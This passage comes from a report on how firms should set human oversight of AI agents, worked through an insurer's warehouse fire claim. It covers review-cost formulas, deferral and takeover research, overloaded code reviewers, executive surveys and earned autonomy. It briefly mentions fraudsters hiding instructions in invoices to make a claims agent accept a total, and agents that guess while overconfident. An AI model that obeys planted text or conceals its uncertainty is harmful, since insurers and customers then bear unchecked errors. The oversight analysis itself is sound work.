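|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | £3,740 |
| 2% | 10% | £22,450 |
| 0.5% | 60% | £14,990 |
| 0.5% | 10% | £89,950 |

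An insurer that buys a better agent and changes nothing else could move from the first row to the last. The agent makes fewer errors, but adjusters may also catch a smaller share of them, because adjusters who rarely find anything stop looking.

The same arithmetic shows how thorough a review should be. If a half-hour review costs £40 and catches 60% of errors, and a two-hour review costs £160 and catches 75%, then with a 2% error rate the longer review reduces the expected loss by a further 0.3% of *L*. That is worth the extra £120 only when an error would cost more than £40,000. A mistake about whether the wholesaler's policy was in force would cost nearly ten times that.

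### What the rule leaves out

The formula treats each claim as a separate gamble, but an agent's errors often have a common cause. At a 2% error rate, 10,000 claims a year produce an average of 200 errors. If the errors are independent, the yearly total will rarely differ from that by more than 30. If they all come from one fault, such as misreading a supplier's new invoice layout, the insurer might see none for three years and 800 in the fourth. The average is the same, but the insurer could find it very hard to pay for the fourth year's errors.

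Some reviews are also worth more than the formula implies because errors can share a cause. An adjuster who spots the first misread invoice and gets the fault fixed may prevent the same loss on 30 later claims. The insurer gets this benefit only if adjusters report the errors they find instead of just correcting the file.

A single catch rate can also mislead. An adjuster might catch 60% of errors by spotting all the small, obvious ones and missing the large ones, which are often harder to see because the agent and the adjuster both accepted the same forged document. The review would then prevent far less than 60% of the losses.

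Rare disasters are hard to include in *L* because the insurer may have no record of one. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost £2,000 each and the other costs £5 million, the average loss is about £7,000, and reviews save more than they cost. But an insurer that looked back at last year's 200 errors would have an 82% chance of finding no disaster among them. If it found none, it would estimate *L* at £2,000 and stop reviewing. Even the correct average is a poor guide if one loss could bankrupt the firm, because a bankrupt firm cannot recover the money on later claims. A payment limit that the agent cannot change may be better protection than review, because it blocks every payment above the limit, while an adjuster with a 60% catch rate misses four disasters in ten.

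*L* also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. If the agent wrongly refuses the wholesaler's £390,000 and the wholesaler never complains, the insurer's accounts show a gain. A rule based on those accounts would have adjusters check for overpayments but not wrongful refusals. Counting the customer's losses removes that bias, but a threshold in pounds still favours large customers. A £3,000 loss hardly matters to a chain of warehouses but might close a market stall, and with a threshold of £3,740 nobody would review the stallholder's claim.

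Firms must carry out some reviews whatever they cost. A sole trader who has a legal right to human intervention after an automated refusal keeps that right even if the review would cost £45 and save £4. If the insurer states in its letters that an adjuster has read the file, an adjuster must read it. The formula also doesn't work for judgement calls such as the question of the pallets, which has no correct answer against which to measure *p*.

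### Choosing which claims to pass on

The 2% error rate is an average over easy and hard claims. An agent that could tell them apart could settle the easy ones and escalate the rest. C.K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1970 for machines that classify patterns. The machine estimates the probability of each possible answer, gives the most likely answer if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the case on, for instance to a person (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*).

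The threshold follows from the costs. If the agent is right with probability *k*, answering costs (1 − *k*) × *L* on average. Passing the case on costs *c*, assuming that the adjuster always gets it right. The agent should therefore answer when

*k* ≥ 1 − *c* / *L*.

To answer without a £40 review, an agent needs to be 80% sure if an error would cost £200, and 98% sure if it would cost £2,000. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same 80% threshold to explain that an agent's confidence doesn't have to be exact, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. For example, an agent that is 88% sure and one that is 96% sure both answer.

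Chow proved that his rule gives the best possible trade-off between errors and cases passed on, provided the probabilities are exactly right. Fumera and his co-authors show that when the estimates are wrong, a separate threshold for each type of answer can do better. They tested this on 10,944 pixels from images of English farmland, which two programs sorted into classes such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy for the same share of pixels passed on. They chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust, but the idea is sensible. If a claims agent is overconfident about stock and too cautious about repairs, the insurer should set a higher confidence threshold for stock than for repairs.

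Chow's rule assumes that passing a case on always costs the same, as though the adjuster were equally good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag dropped that assumption in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). In the simplest version of their method, the system passes a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to get it right. An agent that is 70% sure of its answer about lost income should therefore keep the question if adjusters get such questions right only 60% of the time. An agent that is 95% sure of its answer about the stock should still pass the question to an adjuster who has walked round the warehouse and is right 99% of the time.

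To build such a system, a firm needs past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train one model to choose among them. Because the model learns to answer and to defer at the same time, training can concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard.

In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person labelling pictures, using the mistakes real people had made. The simulated person alone was right about 95.2% of the time. The combined system reached 96.3% and sent the person 48% of the pictures. A simpler method, which estimated the confidence of the model and the person separately and compared them, reached 95.1% but sent only 21%. The combined system therefore needed about 23 extra human decisions for each additional error it avoided. If each decision cost £40, the combined system would be worth choosing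 over the simpler method only where an error cost more than about £930. The simplest version of the system counts errors but not the expert's time, though they note that a firm can add a cost for consulting the expert.

Routing can also make outcomes less fair. In another of their experiments, a system that detected hate speech and offensive language on Twitter flagged innocent posts in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other innocent posts. A simulated expert, equally accurate on both groups, had a gap of 3 points. When the simpler method divided the posts between the system and the expert, the gap grew to 45 points. The exact figure means little because the expert was simulated, but an insurer can't assume that sending some claims to fair adjusters will make its decisions fairer overall. It has to compare outcomes for different groups of customers after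 the routing.

### Agents that guess

These routing rules work only if the agent is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If an agent guesses when it doesn't know the answer, it settles claims it should have escalated, and no adjuster sees the errors.

Consider two claims agents that know equally much, each facing 1,000 claims of which it cannot get 100 right. If an error costs £2,000 and a review £40, and adjusters settle every escalated claim correctly, the agents' costs are very different:

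| Share of those 100 claims on which the agent guesses | Wrong decisions | Claims escalated | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | £121,600 |
| 5% | 5 | 95 | £13,800 |

A low guessing rate is not enough by itself, because an agent that escalated every claim would have a rate of zero and save no work. So an insurer needs to find out how many of its own agent's wrong decisions the agent had marked as doubtful, and how many correct ones it escalated needlessly.

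If the agent's confidence turns out to be a poor guide, the insurer can use other warning signs, such as the agent's recent mistakes or two invoices with the same number. Ordinary software can flag the duplicate number, however sure the agent is of its total.

### When to take back control

Chow's rule applies once per case, but an agent may take dozens of steps on a claim, and a supervisor could take over or hand back control at any of them. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) modelled that choice in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* They start from the premise that one error can lead to others. For example, a claims agent that counts a delivery twice may then overestimate the wholesaler's sales and therefore its lost income.

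They found some evidence of this in records of agents at work. They fitted statistical models to some of 163 programming sessions and tested the models on the rest. A model that used the timing of earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. A second dataset, of 9,017 decisions by agents on multi-step tasks, gave a similar result. But the programming test contained only 52 errors, and they call the analysis exploratory and the labels provisional.

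The model of supervision goes well beyond this evidence. It assumes that:

- each error raises the chance of further errors, and the effect fades with time;
- checking weakens this effect but does not prevent the errors that would have happened anyway;
- the supervisor sees every error as soon as it happens;
- human control costs more than letting the agent run, and each handover has a fee;
- the supervisor sets how urgently to hand over, not the exact moment, so the model does not cover emergency stops.

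Yan and colleagues then trained a policy by trial and error in a simulation. It scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout. Compared with a near-ideal policy that could see the hidden level of risk, it achieved about 93% of the improvement over the agent and about 75% of the improvement over the person. A version that knew how many errors had happened, but not how recently, did worse than leaving the person in charge.

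The best amount of human control varied enormously with the assumptions. These are the shares of time under human control when the agent started in charge:

| Simulation | Time under human control |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% |
| Errors breed half as many further errors | 0.9% |
| Errors breed one and a half times as many | 73.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76.0% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 13.7% |

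An insurer that misjudged the cost of its adjusters by a quarter could therefore end up with several times too much supervision or far too little. The percentages can't be applied to claims work, because nobody has tested the policy outside the simulation, which assumes that checking helps. The simulation also assumes that errors are detected promptly. This assumption fits insurance worst, because an insurer may not discover a double-counted delivery until months after it has paid, if ever. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays could let errors build up before anyone takes over.

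The model supports looking more closely at the rest of a claim when an adjuster finds one error in it, even after the adjuster corrects the figure.

### When reviewers run out of time

The cost rule assumes the insurer can always buy another half-hour of an adjuster's time for £40. But an adjuster can do only 14 half-hour reviews in a seven-hour day. If 60 claims a day pass the test, the real cost of reviewing one of them is what the adjuster would have saved by reviewing another. A review that would save £100 is a bad use of the time if it displaces one that would save £150.

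The adjuster could instead spend seven minutes on each of the 60 claims. If a seven-minute review catches 10% of errors and a half-hour review catches 60%, 14 half-hour reviews prevent 40% more loss than 60 seven-minute ones, assuming all claims have equal risks and losses. The advantage is larger if the adjuster picks the 14 claims with the most at stake.

Delay also grows quickly as adjusters get busier. In the simplest model of a queue, with half-hour reviews and an adjuster who is busy 80% of the time, a claim waits two hours on average before the review starts. At 95%, it waits nine and a half hours. An insurer that estimated the cost of delay in a quiet month will set *c* too low for a busy one.

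Software companies have already run into this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21 a month per developer to 44. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, and cannot tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

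The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This would happen if people had a fixed amount of careful attention and clicked "approve" on any extra work.

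Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The lost reviews may have been catching very little, in which case the company was right to drop them. Or the harm may not have shown up yet, because reversals, as He and colleagues point out, miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The company could use the cost rule to tell which explanation is right, but only if it knew its reviewers' catch rate. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limit on spending for the tools, so other firms may see a smaller surge.

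*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider sample of public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30% of those from "fleet operators", the study's term for contributors whose work showed the strongest signs of automation. In early 2024, before such automation was in use, people had reviewed only about half of these contributors' work, so AI probably explains only part of the gap.

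*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by volume, though its interviews suggest that overloaded teams may be the ones that adopt it. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests to look at first. Prioritizing pull requests is the closer of the two uses to routing, and it addresses the shortage of time more directly.

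### Why nobody can approve everything

Some security specialists argue that people should stop approving agents' actions one at a time. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, as saying that a human in the loop is "just too slow" when the attacker is also using agents. A breach can now take as little as thirty seconds.

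The number of actions agents take is a strong argument against having a person approve each one. A firm can double its agents by paying for more computing, but it has to hire and train people to double its approvals. If an agent handles 300 claims a day and takes 40 actions on each, someone has to approve 12,000 actions a day. At ten seconds each, that takes 33 hours, or full-time work for nearly five adjusters, and ten seconds is too short to catch many errors.

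Some actions may still need approval. Most of the 40 actions are requests for documents and notes on the file, where a mistake costs almost nothing. If an error could cost more than £3,740 on one claim in ten, the insurer would have 30 claims a day to review, which is about a day's work for two adjusters. Speed also matters less for the wholesaler's claim, which can wait until the afternoon, than for the cyberattack in DeSousa's example. Google Cloud also sells automated security tools, so it has an interest in DeSousa's conclusion.

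ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* proposes that people audit agents' rules and limits rather than their individual transactions. The cost rule partly supports this. Suppose an adjuster spends £1,000 worth of time improving the agent's instructions for reading invoices, and the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5% over 10,000 claims. If an error costs £2,000, the insurer saves £100,000. The same £1,000 would pay for 25 individual reviews, which would save about £600. But the agent could not have learned from better invoice instructions that half the wholesaler's racking had stood empty for years, so an adjuster still has to visit the premises for the largest claims.

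## The criteria firms use to choose an arrangement

An insurer might send an adjuster out only on its largest claims. Size is easy to measure, but a £390,000 payment that clearly follows from the policy may need less thought than an £8,000 one that depends on where pallets were stacked. Firms need other criteria, and researchers have begun to ask executives which ones they use.

### The AI Decision Matrix

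*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk in an "AI Decision Matrix". Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open. Risk is how much harm a wrong decision would do, including how hard the harm would be to reverse. The researchers based the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law.

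They also divide each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what would count as success. Acting means gathering information, weighing the options, making the choice and carrying it out. Learning means monitoring the results, being accountable for them and improving the system.

| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Framing | Acting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
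| Routine | Low | Low | People write the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set the guardrails and the tolerance for risk | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner who can change the system |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI work it out together | AI, while people monitor it | The people or teams using the AI |
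| Strategic | High | High | Executive sponsors | People, with support from AI | Executive sponsors |

Separating framing from acting is the most useful part. The six arrangements, from adviser to unsupervised executor, mostly concern acting. In the wholesaler's stock claim, a manager frames the decision by deciding that three weeks' delay costs an honest trader £5,000, and the agent acts by weighing that figure against the chance of fraud. An insurer could automate all the acting and still have an expert set the £5,000 figure.

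The definition of ambiguity is less helpful because it covers both estimates based on thin evidence, such as the lost income, and judgement calls, such as the pallets.

### One New Zealand

MIT CISR's main example is One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company. In 2024 it introduced 15 uses of AI, all of which had met a profit-margin target, according to Sebastian in *Business Models in the AI Era*. By early 2026 it was running more than 50 agents.

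One agent does routine work, turning a marketer's request into a database query that selects customers for a campaign. The agent cut the time needed by 60%, though marketing staff still check the selection before a campaign starts. Agents that upgrade a customer's plan or open a support ticket make consequential decisions. Agents that suggest campaign ideas do exploratory work, because staff can discard a bad idea before any customer sees it.

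The strategic example is managing power in the phone network, where fifteen agents analyse data. Sebastian explains that during a major storm, agents checked which sites had lost power, estimated how much battery capacity those sites needed and how soon they would need generators, and recommended what to do. People made the decisions, which involve trade-offs between reliability, cost and customers' experience.

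One NZ's leaders ruled that the company could never get a customer's price wrong, and used that rule to decide which customer interactions to automate and which needed a person. A wrong price might count as low-risk in the matrix, because a refund usually corrects it, but the company presumably worried that a customer who pays more than an agent quoted will doubt every later quote. Summer Collins, One NZ's head of AI, writes in the company's *AI Trust Report 2026* that trust becomes essential once AI acts on people's behalf.

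An absolute rule should also affect how a firm builds the agent. A language model that writes prices in its replies will probably get one wrong sooner or later. If ordinary software inserts the price from the billing system, the model cannot make one up. MIT CISR does not report how One NZ's agents handle prices or whether any customer has received a wrong one.

The company tries each agent on a small group of customers before extending it to more. It also requires every agent to have a named business owner accountable for the results and for improving the agent. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance manager who worked with the AI team built it and looked after it day to day. Collins compares new agents to "very enthusiastic interns" who need coaching.

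Naming an owner for each agent makes it easier to apply the rule that an agent should have no more autonomy than the firm is prepared to be accountable for, because a senior person may hesitate to put their name to an agent they don't trust. This check is weaker if one executive owns thirty agents.

One NZ changed its arrangements for some decisions over time. In October 2025 Sebastian described the service agents as having humans in the loop. The 2026 briefing describes agents doing the same tasks within guardrails, and argues that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. If both descriptions are accurate, the company removed the approvals in the meantime. It is also automating more of its response to power cuts, although the matrix classes that decision as one people should lead.

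The matrix is better evidence of how executives think about delegation than of which arrangements work, because nobody has compared firms that follow it with firms that don't. One NZ also approved the material about itself.

### Decisions that fit the matrix badly

Suppose a claims agent deducts wear and tear when it values office furniture. Its instructions set a chair's lifespan at five years when eight would be fair, which costs customers an average of £4 per item. Each deduction is unambiguous and trivial, so it would count as routine under the matrix, but over a million items customers lose £4 million.

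Reviewing a £4 mistake would cost £40, so it makes sense to automate these deductions, as the matrix recommends. But an expert could have prevented all the errors by spending two days checking the assumed lifetimes before launch. After launch, the process owner would probably not notice the problem, because the average deduction would look the same every month and few people complain about £4. High volume is therefore a reason to spend more expert time on framing, even when it rules out checking individual decisions.

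Other decisions turn out to be ambiguous only after somebody has made them. A shop claims £6,000 for a burst pipe under a policy that covers sudden bursts but excludes gradual leaks. The plumber's invoice mentions a burst pipe, so the agent pays. Months later another plumber finds that the pipe had been seeping long before it burst. Two adjusters could now disagree about whether the damage was sudden, but nothing in the original file suggested that the claim was ambiguous.

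MIT CISR recognises that decisions can change type. One NZ's marketing agents began by suggesting content, and the teams are now developing campaigns that run from start to finish without staff. One NZ was making this change itself, so it knew about it, but the insurer would learn about the pipe only by chance unless it regularly sent some apparently routine claims to adjusters.

Errors that are easy to reverse can also do serious harm if nobody notices them. After the fire, the agent updates the wholesaler's policy and records the warehouse's rebuilding cost as £800,000 instead of £1.8 million. Anyone could correct this in a minute, but if nobody does and there is another fire, the insurer may treat the building as underinsured and reduce the payment in proportion. The wholesaler would then receive only £80,000 for a £180,000 repair.

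To put a figure on this, let *u* be the chance that someone finds the error while it is still easy to correct, *H* the cost of correcting it then, and *K* the average loss if nobody does. The expected loss from the error is

*u* × *H* + (1 − *u*) × *K*.

Suppose the correction costs £20. A missed error costs £100,000 only if there is another fire, which has a one in fifty chance, so *K* is £2,000. If the insurer finds 90% of such errors in time, each error costs £218 on average. If it finds 20%, each costs £1,604. Asking the customer to confirm the new figure could therefore be worth more than having an adjuster approve it, because the customer knows roughly how much the warehouse is worth.

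The matrix also leaves out people who cause errors on purpose. If traders learn that the agent settles claims under £10,000 without human review, some will claim £9,900. A more technical fraudster might hide text in an invoice instructing the agent to accept the total. The insurer could not detect either risk from an error rate measured on honest claims.

Choosing an arrangement by ambiguity and risk also leaves out the law. Automatically refusing £3,000 to a limited company or to a sole trader involves equal ambiguity and similar risk, but only the sole trader may have a legal right to have a person intervene.

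### Criteria a firm can measure

These cases suggest keeping ambiguity as a criterion, splitting risk into severity, reversibility and detectability, and adding volume, legal duty and exposure to manipulation. An insurer could measure each of these criteria at moderate cost.

| Criterion | How to measure it | What a high-risk result calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Have two adjusters decide the same sample of claims separately, and count how often they disagree | An expert who decides, with the agent as adviser |
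| Severity | Estimate the average and the largest plausible loss from one error, including the customer's | A limit the agent can't change, or an approval gate |
| Reversibility | Check how much of the loss from past errors the firm recovered, and how long it had to act | A gate before the action |
| Detectability | Plant known errors in test files, and record how many staff or customers find and how soon | A check against an independent source |
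| Volume | Count the decisions that depend on the same instruction or model | Expert review of the instruction before launch |
| Legal duty | Ask a lawyer for a yes or no for each type of decision and customer | Whatever the law requires |
| Exposure to manipulation | Have staff submit forged documents and hidden instructions, and count how many succeed | Evidence from someone other than the claimant |

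The ambiguity test can also distinguish disagreements caused by too little evidence from those that come down to judgement. When two adjusters disagree, the insurer can give both of them more evidence and see whether they then agree. If they do, it should get that evidence earlier in similar claims; otherwise, it needs to decide whose judgement will count.

Manipulation may also show up in ordinary claims data. Suppose that before the £10,000 limit, the insurer received about as many claims for £9,000 to £10,000 as for £10,000 to £11,000. If it now receives twice as many in the lower band as in the upper, some customers have probably learned the limit. Honest traders could be trimming their claims to get paid sooner, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud.

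It makes more sense for a firm to consider the criteria in order than to rate each one from 1 to 5 and add up the scores. In a total score, a low volume could cancel out a legal duty, or a small average loss could offset the fact that nobody would ever notice an error. The firm can start with what the law requires, then ask whether anyone would notice an error in time to undo it. For decisions that these questions don't settle, it can use the cost rule to decide whether a review is worthwhile.

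### What firms do in practice

Firms that build agents seem to choose an arrangement mainly by reliability and by how easily they can check the work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, concentrating on 86 respondents whose systems were in use or in pilots. About 68% of these agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand.

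The teams limited how long their agents ran and what they could affect. One agent investigated software faults and wrote reports for engineers but could not change the live system. The only unrestricted agent worked in an isolated test environment, where its changes were checked automatically. Several teams released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and an expert was nearby.

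The closest example to the warehouse claim is an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's cover, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A second model scores its confidence in each answer. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. Similar sampling could have caught the leaking pipe. The team told Pan and colleagues that feedback on errors arrives late, as financial losses or delays for patients. Detectability is therefore poor, and the team compensates with expert review.

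A count of steps is a crude measure of supervision, because an agent could take nine harmless steps and pay out £390,000 on the tenth. The researchers also found the teams largely through their own networks, and the study ended in November 2025, so later models may well run for longer. The study is stronger evidence of why teams limit their agents than of how many steps are typical now.

Surveys of executives suggest that many firms have set formal limits on what AI may decide. In September 2026, KPMG found that 49% of the large US organisations it surveyed had defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not make decisions autonomously. In a separate KPMG survey of businesses around the world, the figure was 43%, according to the trade site Cybersecurity Dive. Of the US organisations, 62% were building, testing or deploying agents. Some of those that had not defined such scenarios may give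 their agents only low-risk tasks, while others may not have decided what limits to set.

An earlier round, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), asked 204 US executives what leads their organisation to override an AI output. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking* (2026) and *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026) put the same question to about 100 executives in each industry. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer.

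| Reason for overriding an AI output | All industries | Banks | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| It conflicts with legal or regulatory requirements | 47% | 52% | 51% |
| Its confidence or quality score is too low | 43% | 40% | 45% |
| It exceeds a preset risk threshold | 29% | 47% | 40% |
| It differs from business judgement | 29% | 19% | 29% |
| Case by case, without formal criteria | 33% | 24% | 23% |

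Banks rely on preset thresholds much more than large firms in general, and chance can't easily explain the difference. This may be because banks have long experience of setting limits on loans and trades. The small difference between banks and technology companies could be due to chance.

The answers match only some of the criteria. Legal duty rightly comes first, but checking for low confidence scores misses errors to which the AI gives high scores. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs the software company Taktile, says the finance industry should worry most about errors that look right. An agent would probably give the wholesaler's double-counted delivery a high confidence score, and the total might not exceed any threshold.

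Wehmeyer describes how banks and insurers combine the arrangements within one process. An agent reads the documents and compares them with the customer's cover, fixed rules then apply the insurer's policy, and people handle the unusual cases. Firms often start with a narrow group of simple cases and add others as the agent proves accurate. Taktile sells software for building such processes, so this account may fit its more careful customers better than the industry as a whole.

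Firms rarely explain their criteria in public, but some have described the arrangement they chose, as Allianz did in saying that a person decides on payments. When the law firm Allen & Overy introduced Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, in 2023, it required a lawyer to review the output carefully. The same year, UC San Diego Health tested AI-written replies to patients' messages, and doctors had to check each draft before sending it. Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues reported in 2024 that those doctors spent more time reading and did not save time replying.

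In all three cases, the firm kept the expert at the final step, where a mistake would reach a customer or patient. The firms could choose this arrangement without measuring ambiguity. It is a reasonable default for a firm that doesn't yet know its error rates, although it places experts where they are most likely to approve passively.

A firm can also have a policy without being able to show that people follow it. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78% of 950 business leaders were not strongly confident that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton and KPMG both sell audits and advice, so they gain if executives worry about governance.

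### When something else settles the matter

Firms sometimes let a deadline determine how much they supervise an agent. In EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 85% of US technology leaders put getting to market quickly ahead of exhaustive vetting. The survey also found that 52% of department-level AI projects were operating without formal approval or oversight, so even a firm with good criteria may not be applying them to many of its projects.

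Putting speed before "exhaustive" vetting is not necessarily reckless, because hardly anything justifies it. A missing approval is harder to defend, since it means nobody senior has considered even the obvious risks. Bolling (2026) reports in *When the machine should stop and call a human* that Deloitte found nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only one in five had mature governance for them.

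Cost can also lead firms to use agents less. Nearly half of the business leaders in another KPMG survey had scaled back AI agents because the agents cost more than they were worth, according to Technology Magazine's *While AI scales, capabilities are tested* (2026). An insurer that withdraws an agent for this reason returns the work to its adjusters, even if they do it no better than the agent did.

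Predicted savings can be just as misleading. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It withdrew the decision the following month and admitted its assessment of the jobs had been wrong.

Software suppliers often choose the arrangement without the customer noticing. KPMG (2026) reports that 47% of the leaders it surveyed in early 2026 relied on trusted technology providers to build their agents. An insurer that does this starts with the supplier's settings. If automatic triggers bypass the default approvals, as they can in HubSpot's Breeze, the insurer may lose its approval step when it automates its inbox. Updates can also disrupt a customer's work. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that new models broke their existing processes, so they had to keep older models running alongside the new ones.

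Competition is a stronger reason to review less, because customers do care about speed. Suppose a rival starts paying small claims within a day, and the insurer now loses one customer in 200, each worth £2,000, because its gate adds two days. This delay costs £10 per claim. With a 2% error rate and a 60% catch rate, the loss above which a £40 review is worthwhile rises from about £3,740 to about £4,570, so the insurer should review somewhat fewer claims. But the rival's speed is not evidence about the error rate of the insurer's own agent, so "because everyone else has" is a poor reason for a manager to remove the gate altogether.

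### The warehouse claim, step by step

For the wholesaler's claim, the criteria lead to different arrangements for different steps. The table applies to an agent that reads documents well and an insurer that hasn't yet measured how good the agent's judgement is.

| Step | Arrangement | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Request records and book a surveyor | Unsupervised executor | Mistakes are cheap, and the recipient is likely to notice them |
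| Send a fire investigator | Unsupervised executor, within a spending limit | Evidence disappears while the request waits for approval |
| Check that the policy was in force and covers fire | Executor behind an approval gate | The check takes minutes, and an error could cost £390,000 |
| Decide what started the fire | Adviser | Evidence is scarce, and an error might never come to light |
| Decide whether the wholesaler took reasonable precautions | Adviser | Judgement call, with severe consequences for the wholesaler |
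| Estimate the repairs | Handler of routine cases | The builder's final invoice will expose most errors |
| Value the stock | Drafter | The agent matches invoices well, but the claimant supplies them |
| Pay for the stock now or investigate | Drafter, setting out both options | Judgement call about the cost of delay |
| Estimate the lost income | Drafter | No later document will show the true figure |
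| Apply the excess and the policy limits | Ordinary software | Arithmetic |
| Release the payment | Executor behind an approval gate | Large, hard to reverse and attractive to fraudsters |
| Refuse or reduce the claim | Adviser | Possibly irreversible, and the law may require a person |

Sending the investigator is the clearest case for letting the agent act alone. An unnecessary visit might cost £1,500. Requiring approval could prevent that, but if the request waits in a queue until Wednesday, contractors may already have permanently removed the charger and the wiring around it, putting a larger sum at risk.

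For repairs, the agent checks the builder's estimate line by line. It accepts each item that is within 10% of the surveyor's figure and escalates the rest, such as a loading bay that the old warehouse never had. If the insurer pays most of the money against invoices as the work proceeds, it can also correct an early mistake in a later payment.

Lost income is a smaller item than the repairs but needs closer attention, because nobody can check the figure later. The adjuster should therefore choose which earlier years to use before seeing any total. The agent can then calculate the result and show how much the figure would change if other years were used.

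The adjuster can make the decision about the stock easier by splitting the claim. If only £40,000 of the £90,000 is in doubt, the insurer can pay £50,000 now and investigate the rest. An honest wholesaler then has money to buy new stock, so the delay does less harm, and the insurer hasn't paid anything it might need to recover. Somebody at the insurer still has to decide how much the remaining delay matters, but a mistake would have smaller consequences.

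Before releasing the money, the adjuster should see the agent's list of unmatched and duplicate invoices, not just the total. Someone should also confirm the bank details by calling a phone number that was on file before the fire, because a fraudster who has taken over the wholesaler's email account could change the details in a message that appears genuine.

The adjuster has to make any decision to refuse a claim, even if everything else has gone smoothly. Bolling argues that people should keep the decisions that depend on a relationship, such as which customer needs a phone call rather than another automated email. An owner about to learn that the insurer won't pay for the warehouse surely needs a call. The call may also reveal a fact that changes the decision, such as what the charger's manual permits.

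If all of this takes the adjuster six hours, it costs £480 at £40 per half-hour, or about 0.1% of the payment. The same allocation would make no sense for the £300 freezer claim, where the agent could check the cover, value the contents and pay without anyone's approval. Only a refusal would go to an adjuster. Ordinary software could check whether an earlier claim had included the same photograph of a ruined freezer.

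## What evidence justifies loosening or tightening supervision

The division of work on the warehouse claim suits an insurer that hasn't yet measured its agent's judgement. After a few months, a manager will notice from the record that the adjusters approved nearly everything and will propose removing a gate. Whether the record justifies that depends on how many claims it covers and how carefully anyone checked them.

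### Earned autonomy

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) propose that firms relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". One reason they give is approval fatigue. Their report on managing agents is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research.

To apply this, the firm deploying an agent has to decide how much autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it. It also has to keep checking that the agent still behaves like the one it tested, without relying on the agent's own reports. Bengio and colleagues leave the thresholds to each firm, which makes sense because an error rate acceptable for spoiled food may be too high for warehouse fires. An insurer could use the cost rule to set its threshold at the error rate below which a review costs more than it saves.

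An agent's "earned" autonomy rests on its record as evidence of how it will handle similar claims, and is not a reward. Ten good months on freezer claims don't justify letting it handle a warehouse claim.

### How many clean claims are enough

Suppose the insurer checks *n* claims and finds no errors. If the agent gets a share *p* of claims wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

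*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

When a check of n claims finds no errors, the rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate. The bound is 2% after 150 error-free claims and 0.1% after 3,000. The true rate may be much lower, but an agent that gets 2% of claims wrong would still get through 150 without an error about one time in twenty.

Insisting on a perfect record also rejects many good agents. An agent that gets only 0.5% of claims wrong has a 47% chance of completing 150 without an error. The insurer can tolerate a few errors if it checks more claims:

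| Errors found | Claims needed to support 2% | Claims needed to support 0.1% |
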